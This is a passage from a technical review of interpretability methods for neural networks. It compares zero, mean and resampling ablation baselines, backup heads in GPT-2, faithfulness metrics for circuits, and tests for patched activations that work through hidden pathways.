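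*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that components oppose one another in normal runs. It compares what successive layers add to the residual stream, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, many layers partly cancelled the output of the layer just before. The typical cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The cancellation grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's contribution. It was absent early in training and emerged later, so the models had learned it.

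However, Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers discovered the backup heads, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't be the whole explanation there.

### Are the backup heads dormant?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They paired each prompt with one in which the two names were swapped, and varied the dose in two of the three name movers. The change could reach ten heads from the published circuit, all in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. The team concludes that the apparent backup is the release of opposition that was already present.

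Most of that release comes from head 10.7, which nobody had classed as a backup. It is the negative name mover that changed sign in the original experiment, and its slope γ is −0.886. Later research had found that it suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. The slopes of the seven backup heads in the test add up to only −0.32, though the comparison is rough because their effects may overlap.

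Two of those backups, heads 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* had listed both among the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. Of the other two, head 9.0 is in the same layer as the name movers, so the intervention can't affect it, and head 10.10 has a slope of just −0.018. The evidence for counterweights is therefore weakest for the heads that look most like real substitutes. The team reports that all ten heads pass the test under another method of calculating their contributions, so the result for heads 10.1 and 10.6 is inconclusive.

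The design may also have kept the backup heads from responding. The third name mover could still work normally. Changing the dose also alters which name the two ablated heads favour but preserves whatever their outputs on the two prompts have in common. That common part may signal to later heads that a name has already been copied. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later heads may copy a name only if no earlier head has done so, and note that the backup heads do copy names in other kinds of text. If they are right, zeroing the name movers could activate the backup heads, while changing the dose would not.

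A neuron outputs one number, so every replacement value has a place on the dose scale. An attention head outputs many numbers, and zero or the mean may not lie on the line between its outputs on two prompts. In that case, the dose describes only part of what the ablation changes.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) defend the idea of dormant backups. When they zeroed all three name movers in GPT-2 Small, the correct name's lead changed by only 0.28 logits from its usual 2.57. Zeroing the name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

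They then zeroed each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best comparable method that used only the intact model. When the team removed the name movers while freezing the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply.

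The freezing test shows that these heads produce the compensation, but it can't show that they were dormant. A head that opposed the right answer in the normal run would keep opposing it when frozen, which would also lower the answer's lead. The ranking is better evidence of dormancy. Gong and colleagues score the size of each head's effect, ignoring its direction, so a head that went from −0.5 to +0.5 would gain little. The heads they find must therefore have had smaller effects before. But a head that went from −0.1 to +0.5 would also score well, so a high-ranking head could still have weakly opposed the right answer in the normal run.

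Both accounts may be partly right about GPT-2 Small. Head 10.7 is a strong counterweight, and the ranking is a poor way to detect it because the head already had a large effect. Some of the weaker heads may be closer to true backups.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether any large disturbance would produce the same response. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far their removal changed the model's output. When they removed these groups, a known backup ranked above another head only 40 percent of the time, no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in an image model with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. It similarly finds that compensation depends on the block's content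 and not on the size of the disturbance.

These controls make it unlikely that the compensation is a general reaction to an unnatural state. They don't rule out a more specific effect of the baseline, such as zeroing a signal that normally keeps the backups inactive. They also don't distinguish backups from counterweights, since both respond to what the missing component computed.

### Recomputation and adaptation

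Whichever account is correct, an ablated network compensates because its later components compute their outputs from a changed residual stream. The weights stay fixed, and the compensation is complete within a single run. If the researcher restores the component, the next run on the same input is identical to the original.

An organism can change over hours or days after it loses a component. Gene activity changed in the egfl7 mutants, and the sensitivity of neurons probably changed in the finches that lost Nif. A network would adapt in a comparable way only if training continued after the component was removed.

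A network's later layers respond to an ablation in the same run, so measuring quickly, which biologists do to limit adaptation, doesn't help. But researchers can freeze those layers at their normal outputs and measure the direct effect alone, which requires more control than biologists have over a living animal.

The closest biological parallel to a counterweight is probably RPL22, a protein that suppresses a related gene in healthy mice, but after a knockout the cell has to make more of the related protein before it can compensate. The influence of the baseline also has a biological parallel, because whether some zebrafish mutants compensated depended on how researchers had disabled the gene.

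### Separating backups from counterweights

A decisive experiment would weaken the signal in small steps from its normal strength. A counterweight's contribution should begin to change at once, whereas a dormant backup's should stay flat until the signal falls below a threshold. Researchers would need to choose the components by their response to ablation, since choosing them by label could miss the backups. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would fail in any setting where a component barely depends on the core in the normal run and becomes active only under ablation.

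Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are good candidates for this test. The experiment should control all three name movers together and weaken both the common part of their outputs and the part that distinguishes the two names. Researchers should also hold normalisation fixed and repeat the steps with several replacement values. If 10.1 and 10.6 switched on only when the replacement was zero, the baseline would be the likely cause. If they also switched on with replacements that resemble the name movers' ordinary outputs on text with no name to copy, that would be strong evidence for a real backup.

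## How much the choice of baseline changes the result

In the toy model, zeroing a component does twice as much damage as replacing it with its mean. When the model has a hidden pathway, zeroing does about 2,400 times as much. In principle, the results from two baselines can differ by any amount. Li and Janson found that in GPT-2 Small, zeroing did about 17 times as much damage on average as using the best constant. But most researchers choose between zero and the mean, and several teams have now run the same experiment with both.

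### Zeros and means in the same experiment

If a component's average output is close to zero, zero and mean ablation replace that output with nearly the same value, so their results have to be similar. This seems to explain the closest agreement on record, which comes from *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for the parts of seven language models that handle grammar. Their units are single numbers in the residual stream, recorded after each layer. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, such as agreement between subject and verb, they picked the 1 percent of units that best distinguished correct from incorrect sentences. They then set these units to zero and used new sentence pairs to test how often the model still gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

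When the team repeated the experiment using mean activations instead of zeros, the drops in accuracy correlated with the earlier ones at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The five models with high correlations have mean activations of about 0.0001 or less, so the two ablations were nearly the same. GPT-2 XL's mean activations are often well away from zero.

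The mean may also be unusual. Standard mean ablation gives each unit its own average, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe theirs as an average over all units in all layers. If every unit received that one number, it could be near zero even when many units had averages far from zero, because positive and negative activations would largely cancel.

Averaged over the seven models, zeroing the grammar units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points, and replacing their activations with the mean lowered it by 7.88. The baseline mattered much more for randomly chosen units, where zeroing lowered accuracy by 1.68 points and mean replacement lowered it by 5.82. The extra damage from ablating the grammar units therefore shrank from 5.9 points with zeroing to 2.1 with the mean. The two replacement values hardly differed in five of the models, so most of the change probably came from Gemma and GPT-2. If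 all of it did, the damage from ablating random units rose by an average of about 14 points in those two models.

The best comparison for whole attention heads comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026). *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for maths. Zeroing all five lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. On plain arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Both methods lowered scores on tests of general language ability by only 1.0 point. The GSM8K results varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points, so the 4.3-point difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Zeroing five random heads lowered the score by about 6 points, so either baseline supports the conclusion that the five heads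 matter for maths.

However, the team had used zero ablation to find the heads. They zeroed 100 different random groups of heads, then used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the drops. The later test shows that the heads chosen this way also matter under mean ablation, but not whether a search using means would have chosen the same ones.

Bair and colleagues also excluded a few "universal heads" in the first two layers, because removing any of them damaged many abilities at once. Without one of these heads, the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning. It also kept returning a prime-checking function when asked to write other programs. Another universal head attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, which is the same for every input, so its output probably varies little. Such a head could look useless under mean ablation even if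 zero ablation made it seem essential. The comparison therefore leaves out the heads for which the two baselines are most likely to give different results.

### Circuits in five models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* runs a broader test on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. It built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and from individual MLP neurons. It chose them with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate the importance of every part instead of ablating the parts one at a time. It then ablated each circuit with zeros and again with means.

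The table gives two measures, averaged over models and tasks. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than a random control, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's is.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
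|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusion, that the neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks than the component circuits, holds under both baselines. The drops in accuracy under the two baselines correlate at 0.97 for components with both attribution methods, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Necessity changed most in the neuron circuits that RelP found in the two Llama models, falling from about 0.48 to 0.39 in one and 0.36 in the other.

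The neuron circuits look more specific under mean ablation, perhaps because the team averaged activations over altered prompts from the task it was testing. When it ablated another task's circuit, the replacement values still carried whatever those prompts had in common, so the ablation may have done less damage.

### Ablating everything except the circuit

Researchers also test a circuit by keeping it and ablating the rest of the model. If the circuit still produces most of the model's usual behaviour, they call it faithful. The choice of baseline seems to affect the result of this test more than it affects the result of ablating the circuit itself.

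Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, ran both tests on circuits for classifying Indonesian text as positive or negative. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average circuit had about 63 of the 512 attention heads. With the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 81 percent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 43 percent for random heads from outside the circuit. Mean-ablating the circuit removed 53 percent of the accuracy, compared with 14 percent for the random heads. With zero ablation, the keep-only scores varied more, but removing the circuit still did more damage on average than removing any control group, both in this model and in one with 3 billion parameters.

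Nur'aini and colleagues consider zeroing harsher and a poor match for their search method, which measures how far each head departs from its mean. The number of heads replaced may also matter, since removing the circuit replaces about 63 heads, while keeping only the circuit replaces about 449. Zeroing those 449 heads removes all their average outputs at once, so the remaining heads receive a residual stream unlike any they received in training.

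*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* provides the best-known evidence that these scores are sensitive to the ablation procedure. It retested the published GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification. The original researchers had replaced activations outside the circuit with their means and found that the circuit kept 87 percent of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Using resampled activations instead of means gave systematically lower scores. Other changes to the procedure pushed some scores above 100 percent or below zero, and might have led the original researchers to choose a different circuit.

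Some of the disagreement comes from the information the replacement value carries. In another of the retested tasks, the language model Pythia-2.8B has to identify whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives roughly the 33 percent expected from random guessing, as it should if the model has lost all information about the athlete. Resampling gives 0 percent, because each replacement comes from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the model confidently names that sport instead. A circuit that scores 20 percent would look much better against the resampling floor than against the mean-ablation floor.

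### Does the ablation define the task?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* concludes that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a correct circuit, because the ablation is part of the task. In the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, GPT-2 has to predict that the next word is a name and which name it is. A researcher who wants the circuit to do both should replace ablated activations with zeros, while one who assumes that a name comes next should replace them with their means, which preserve that information.

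An experiment on two tiny models, including the one that tracks the proportion of x's, supports this. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, and none fully recovered the "true" ones. The methods used or approximated resampling, but the list of true connections included those needed only under zero ablation. When the later team counted only the connections needed under resampling as correct, and had all the methods score individual connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

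The argument that baselines disagree because they test different questions works well for zeros and means, which remove different things. It works less well for means and resampled values from the same prompts, which remove the same information and so set the circuit the same task. If their scores still differ, the replacement values must be affecting the model in some other way, such as by adding false information.

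### Other choices that matter as much

The same retest varied several other parts of the procedure. Ablating individual connections between components instead of whole components raised the GPT-2 circuit's score substantially. Ablating every position in the text, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the score. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

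The result even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the intact model, and by 3 and 1 when only the circuit is left. Averaging the leads first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 percent and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. On the real data, the second method also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

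The way researchers choose the parts to ablate can matter more than the baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, switching from zeros to means changed the average necessity of component circuits by 0.03, but switching the circuit-finding method from EAP-IG to RelP lowered it from 0.56 to 0.11 under zero ablation. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, tripling the number of trial ablations in the search for maths heads increased the damage on GSM8K from 40.6 to 52.4 points, a bigger change than switching between zeros and means produced.

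A researcher also has to decide where in the calculation to write the zero. Each attention head in a layer produces a short list of numbers. The layer joins these lists and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection, to get the list it adds to the residual stream. Suppose two heads each produce one number, a and b, and the projection turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Zeroing the first number before the projection gives (b, −b), which removes only the first head's contribution. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, a − b), which removes part of each head's contribution.

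Researchers can remove a head correctly after the projection if they calculate its contribution separately. Here the first head adds (a, a), and subtracting that also gives (b, −b). But a program that zeroes a slice of the mixed output still runs normally and gives every "head" a score. Those scores need not resemble the real heads' effects, and using a mean instead of zero wouldn't fix this.

### Matched controls

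Removing parts of a network can do damage even if they have nothing to do with the task. As a control, researchers ablate other parts chosen at random and compare the damage. The control has to use the same baseline as the main experiment, because the damage from random parts also depends on the baseline. In the grammar study, this damage more than tripled when the baseline changed.

The result also depends on how many units are removed. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed 1 percent of units, zeroing the chosen units lowered performance by 5.9 points more than zeroing random ones. At 5 percent, the chosen units lowered it by 15.2 points and random ones by 12.7, so the gap shrank to 2.5 points even though the drop from zeroing the chosen units had doubled.

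A fair control also needs the same mix of component types as the circuit. In one of the Llama models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, MLP layers are only about 4 percent of the components but up to 41 percent of a circuit. A random control would consist almost entirely of attention heads, which are much smaller than MLP layers. The paper therefore uses controls from outside the circuit that match its number of heads and MLP layers. If an intact model has 90 percent accuracy, but 30 percent without the circuit and 75 percent without the control, the circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5.

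A control can't always match a circuit exactly. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and the component circuits that EAP-IG finds include most of them. Too few are left to build a control with the same number of MLP layers, so these circuits may look more necessary than they are.

Two ablations that remove the same number of components can also move the residual stream by very different distances. Researchers can control for this, as in the MambaVision study, by comparing the ablation with a size-matched null, an unrelated change of the same length. If both do equal damage, the size of the disturbance alone may explain the ablation's effect.

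Each baseline needs its own null because each changes the activation by a different amount. In the toy model, mean ablation moves it by 1, while zeroing moves it by about 100. A null in a random direction may also disturb the model too little, because the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a random direction will usually overlap little with the few that later components respond to most strongly. A group of real heads writes in directions that the model uses, so the MambaVision study and Gong and colleagues' matched groups of heads are stronger evidence together than either would be alone.

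### Checking that the information is gone

Sometimes researchers remove one direction from an activation instead of a whole component, because they think that direction represents a particular property. They often find it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the property from the activation. If the activation h is a list of numbers and w is a direction of length 1, removing the direction gives

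h′ = h − (h·w)w

A probe that reads the property from h·w will now always get h′·w = h·w − h·w = 0. It can't distinguish any two inputs, so its accuracy falls to chance. This would happen whether or not the property could still be read from the rest of the activation, so the researcher can't use the drop in accuracy to tell whether the property is gone.

If an activation contains two copies of s, as (s, s), and a probe reads only the first, removing that copy makes the probe useless. But a new probe trained on the altered activations would read the second copy and recover s perfectly. Refitting the probe therefore tests whether the information is gone, though a simple probe may miss information stored in a more complicated form. Even if a probe recovers the information, that doesn't show that the network uses it.

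Refitting the probe also helps separate the effects of lost information from those of a strange baseline. Setting the direction to zero or to its mean replaces it with a constant, which a refitted probe can learn to ignore, so probe accuracy should be the same either way. The rest of the network doesn't retrain, so it may react very differently to the two constants. If it does, the difference can't come from the lost information, because both replacements remove the same information.

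### When one baseline is enough

Researchers can often predict whether zero and mean ablation will give similar results by comparing the size of a component's mean output with how much that output varies. When the mean is small relative to the variation, the two replacements are similar and one is enough. In the toy model, the mean is 100 times the typical variation, so using only one baseline would be a poor choice.

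One baseline may also be enough when the effect is large and the claim is modest, as with the finding that five heads in Llama-3.1-8B matter for maths. A single baseline gives much weaker support for a ranking of components with similar scores, or for any claim that a circuit can do a task without the rest of the model. These claims need several baselines, with matched controls for each.

A disagreement between baselines can then be informative, for example as a sign that the model relies on a component's constant output.

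Outside GPT-2 Small, these comparisons mostly changed the baseline only after the components to test had been chosen. There is still no comparison in larger models that repeats the search with each baseline and then tests each resulting set of components with all the other baselines. Such a comparison should use ordinary text and include resampled and optimal values as well as zeros and means. The universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to start.

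## Whether an unnatural state makes the conclusion wrong

An intervention can put a network in a state it never reaches by itself and still support a correct conclusion. If the unnatural part of the state doesn't affect later layers, the network behaves as it would have in a natural state. The conclusion becomes unreliable when the unnatural part produces the result, as it did when zeroing a component switched on the silent unit in the 100 + s example.

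Most research on this question studies interventions meant to change a model's answer, not removals. A researcher copies part of the model's state from one input into its run on another, then checks whether the model gives the answer that fits the first input. These interventions closely resemble counterfactual ablation and have the same risk, that the altered state may produce the expected result for an unexpected reason.

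### How two natural states make an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that copying perfectly ordinary values can create an unnatural state. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its natural states fill a disc with centre c and radius r. One input gives the state c + u and another gives c + v, where neither u nor v is longer than r. A researcher takes the first number from the first state and the second number from the second. The patched state is c + (u₁, v₂), and its distance d from the centre satisfies

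d² = u₁² + v₂²

Each term can be as large as r². If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original states lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched state lies √2 r from the center, about 41 percent farther out than the edge.

Whether the patched state lands inside the natural range depends on the pair. With u = (0, r) and v = (r, 0), it lands exactly on the centre. A researcher who checks a few pairs may see nothing wrong, even though other pairs land outside. Grant and colleagues show that such pairs exist for almost any shape. Patching some of the numbers is safe only if the natural range contains every combination of the values that each number takes separately. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets that condition. If two numbers tend to rise and fall together, their natural states don't fill such a box.

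The team also measured the problem in three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations, so that the model treats a member of one group as a member of the other.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features, and researchers often run the model on the rebuilt version.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions in an activation that seem to encode a chosen variable. It adjusts the directions until swapping values along them changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts.

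Grant and colleagues tested the first two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. They paired each altered activation with a natural one it was supposed to imitate. They calculated the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other.

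The measurements cover one published use of each method, so they can't show how large the divergence usually is. They do make it hard to argue that leaving the natural range is enough to refute a conclusion, because researchers would then have to reject much of what they have learned from these methods. Grant and colleagues don't claim that leaving the range is enough.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

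Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two numbers. Changing them from (2, 3) to (102, −97) may take the activation far outside its natural range, but the sum is still 5, so everything downstream stays the same. In general, if a layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh.

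Unnatural combinations can be harmless too. Suppose two numbers normally rise and fall together, but later layers use only the sign of the second. Copying a small positive value of the second number into a run where both were large creates a pair that never occurs naturally. The second number is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The circuit adds up the outputs of three units and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B into an A, mean-difference patching adds the average A state minus the average B state.

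| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both B states. On the first, the score comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. On the second, it comes from unit 1, which also responds to one of the natural A states. Someone who saw only the answers would consider the two successes equally good.

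As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. Unit 3 becomes inactive and the total drops to zero, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the success. The check doesn't clearly show this, because the nearest mixture is halfway between the two A states, and the circuit doesn't classify that point as A either. The second patched state moves to the same point, so it also fails the check, even though it never used unit 3.

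A hidden pathway can also go undetected until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, a third class, C, becomes more likely as a separate context value rises. After the patch on the first B state, the circuit outputs A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if it is higher. On a natural state, a context value of 0.9 would never produce C. An experimenter who tested only low context values would see only A and record the patch as a success.

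### Harm depends on the claim

In the A and B circuit, adding the vector makes the model answer A for both B states, so unit 3 is as good as any other if the researcher only wants to control the model. But the claim that the patch shows how the model normally recognises A is false for the first B state. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no divergence is harmless or pernicious in itself.

Even a change that doesn't affect a layer's output can mislead someone who studies the layer's individual weights. Changing (2, 3) to (102, −97), for example, leaves the sum at 5 but changes both numbers being added. A researcher may also push an activation along a direction that supposedly has no effect, to check that it really has none.

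The same reasoning applies to removal. Zeroing certain heads can show that a model works without them, as it did for the larger model in *Thinking Sparks!*, but showing what those heads normally contribute takes more evidence.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers were arguing about a case of this kind before Grant and colleagues named the two types of divergence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

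h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input, but nothing uses its value, so it is disconnected. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal.

Now suppose a researcher patches the network along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The input is 1, and the patched value comes from a run with input 5. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because h₁ differs. But the patch divides the difference of 4 equally between h₁ and h₂, changing the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had replaced h₃. The direction therefore appears to carry the input, even though h₁ doesn't affect the output and the patch works only by activating h₂, which is normally inactive.

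Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. To pick the correct name, the model uses a signal about which of the two names came first. Attention heads write this signal to the residual stream, and the name movers read it. MLP layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found no significant role for it. The team used DAS to search for a single direction that carried the signal, first in the layer's hidden activations and then in the residual stream. They swapped activations between prompts with the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the correct name's lead disappeared. A loss of more than 100 percent means the wrong name was ahead on average.

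| What the team replaced | Lead lost | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly improved the model's performance, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half the lead. Most of that effect vanished when the team removed the part of the direction that doesn't change the layer's output. Such a part is easy to find because the layer's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that misleading directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

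Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped to develop DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing prevents natural activations from varying along directions that have no effect on later layers, so a good direction will often have a part with no effect. In the three-unit network, they divide the correct direction, h₃, into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. They calculate that patching along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test for a misleading direction would reject the correct direction.

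That calculation leaves the first part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching along directions of length 1, and at that length the same part gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. However, the test then accepts the misleading direction too. The network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it. The part of the misleading direction that affects the output therefore points the same way as the first part, and after rescaling it also gives 5. The test can distinguish more in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

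Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is to the evidence from real models. The direction in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They had seen success rates of around 85 percent in other work with DAS. Losing half the lead can also mean very little. If the model prefers the right name with a probability of 0.505, and the patch reduces this to 0.5025, this counts as a loss of about 50 percent, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues also studied factual recall, using directions trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a search with so little data may find a direction that works only for that pair.

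Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the lead by half is significant even if it can't flip the answer alone. The model favoured the right name by average odds of about 33 to 1, so their result doesn't come from near ties like the one in Wu and colleagues' example.

The two sides reach much the same practical conclusion about this MLP layer, that GPT-2 doesn't keep the signal there. A researcher who looked only at the lead could miss this, but the flipped predictions or a swap of the whole layer would have given a warning. Neither paper measured how often published results depend on such a direction.

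### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding their own hidden pathways to trained models. They used GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "The keys near the cabinet are". In the other, which they call the gender task, it had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

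Each planted unit measures the model's activity in one direction and stays at zero until that activity exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest value on any of their prompts, so planting the units changes none of the model's normal answers. They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions. In the first, the units affected the output directly. In the second, they drove one existing neuron, and in the third, 64. In the fourth, they drove 128 but kept each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural.

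Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions. Whenever one produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted units and repeated it. If the answer flipped back, they classed the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

They then asked which tests could identify these cases without access to the switch. They scored each test by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the test gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A test with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank the two in the wrong order.

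One obvious test measures how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, which means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. A second measure, the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, did no better. Neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62 on either task.

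Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This is probably due in part to their design, which set the strength of the planted units so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of natural activity moves the answer's lead by about 3, a large change compared with many natural leads. Weaker pathways would need bigger pushes, and distance might then be more informative. Distance did better at identifying, among all interventions including failures, those where planted units supplied most of the decision. The nearest-neighbour measure scored 0.53 to 0.84 on this task. It gives some indication that an intervention has triggered a pathway, but it is a poor way to decide which successful interventions to believe.

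### Testing downstream

In their own test, Liu and Chen record the range of values that each MLP neuron downstream of the intervention takes on natural inputs with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping each of these neurons to its range. If the answer depended on neurons outside their range, much of its lead should disappear. If the lead is 4 after the intervention and 1 after clamping, and the typical lead on natural inputs is 5, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

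A second version first moves each layer's activity towards the combinations found in similar natural runs, then clamps the neurons. The table compares these with three tests of the altered activation itself. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural activations vary little. Grant and colleagues' procedure isolates the unnatural part of an activation, adds it to natural activations and checks whether the output changes. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

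| Test | AUROC when single neurons or units leave their range | AUROC when only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restoring natural combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

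Clamping works well in the first column, but the comparison there favours it. When the planted units are silent on every natural input, clamping holds them at zero, which is almost the same as using the switch that defines the correct answer. Liu and Chen therefore treat these cases as sanity checks and the second column as the real test. In the second column, restoring natural combinations helps in the Pythia models, scoring 0.73 to 0.85, but it scores 0.48 on Qwen's gender task.

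The individual scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for clamping and from 0.72 to 0.51 for Grant and colleagues' procedure. Clamping's advantage over the two simplest distance measures is large enough to remain after such changes, and it appeared for all three random seeds in each of the larger models.

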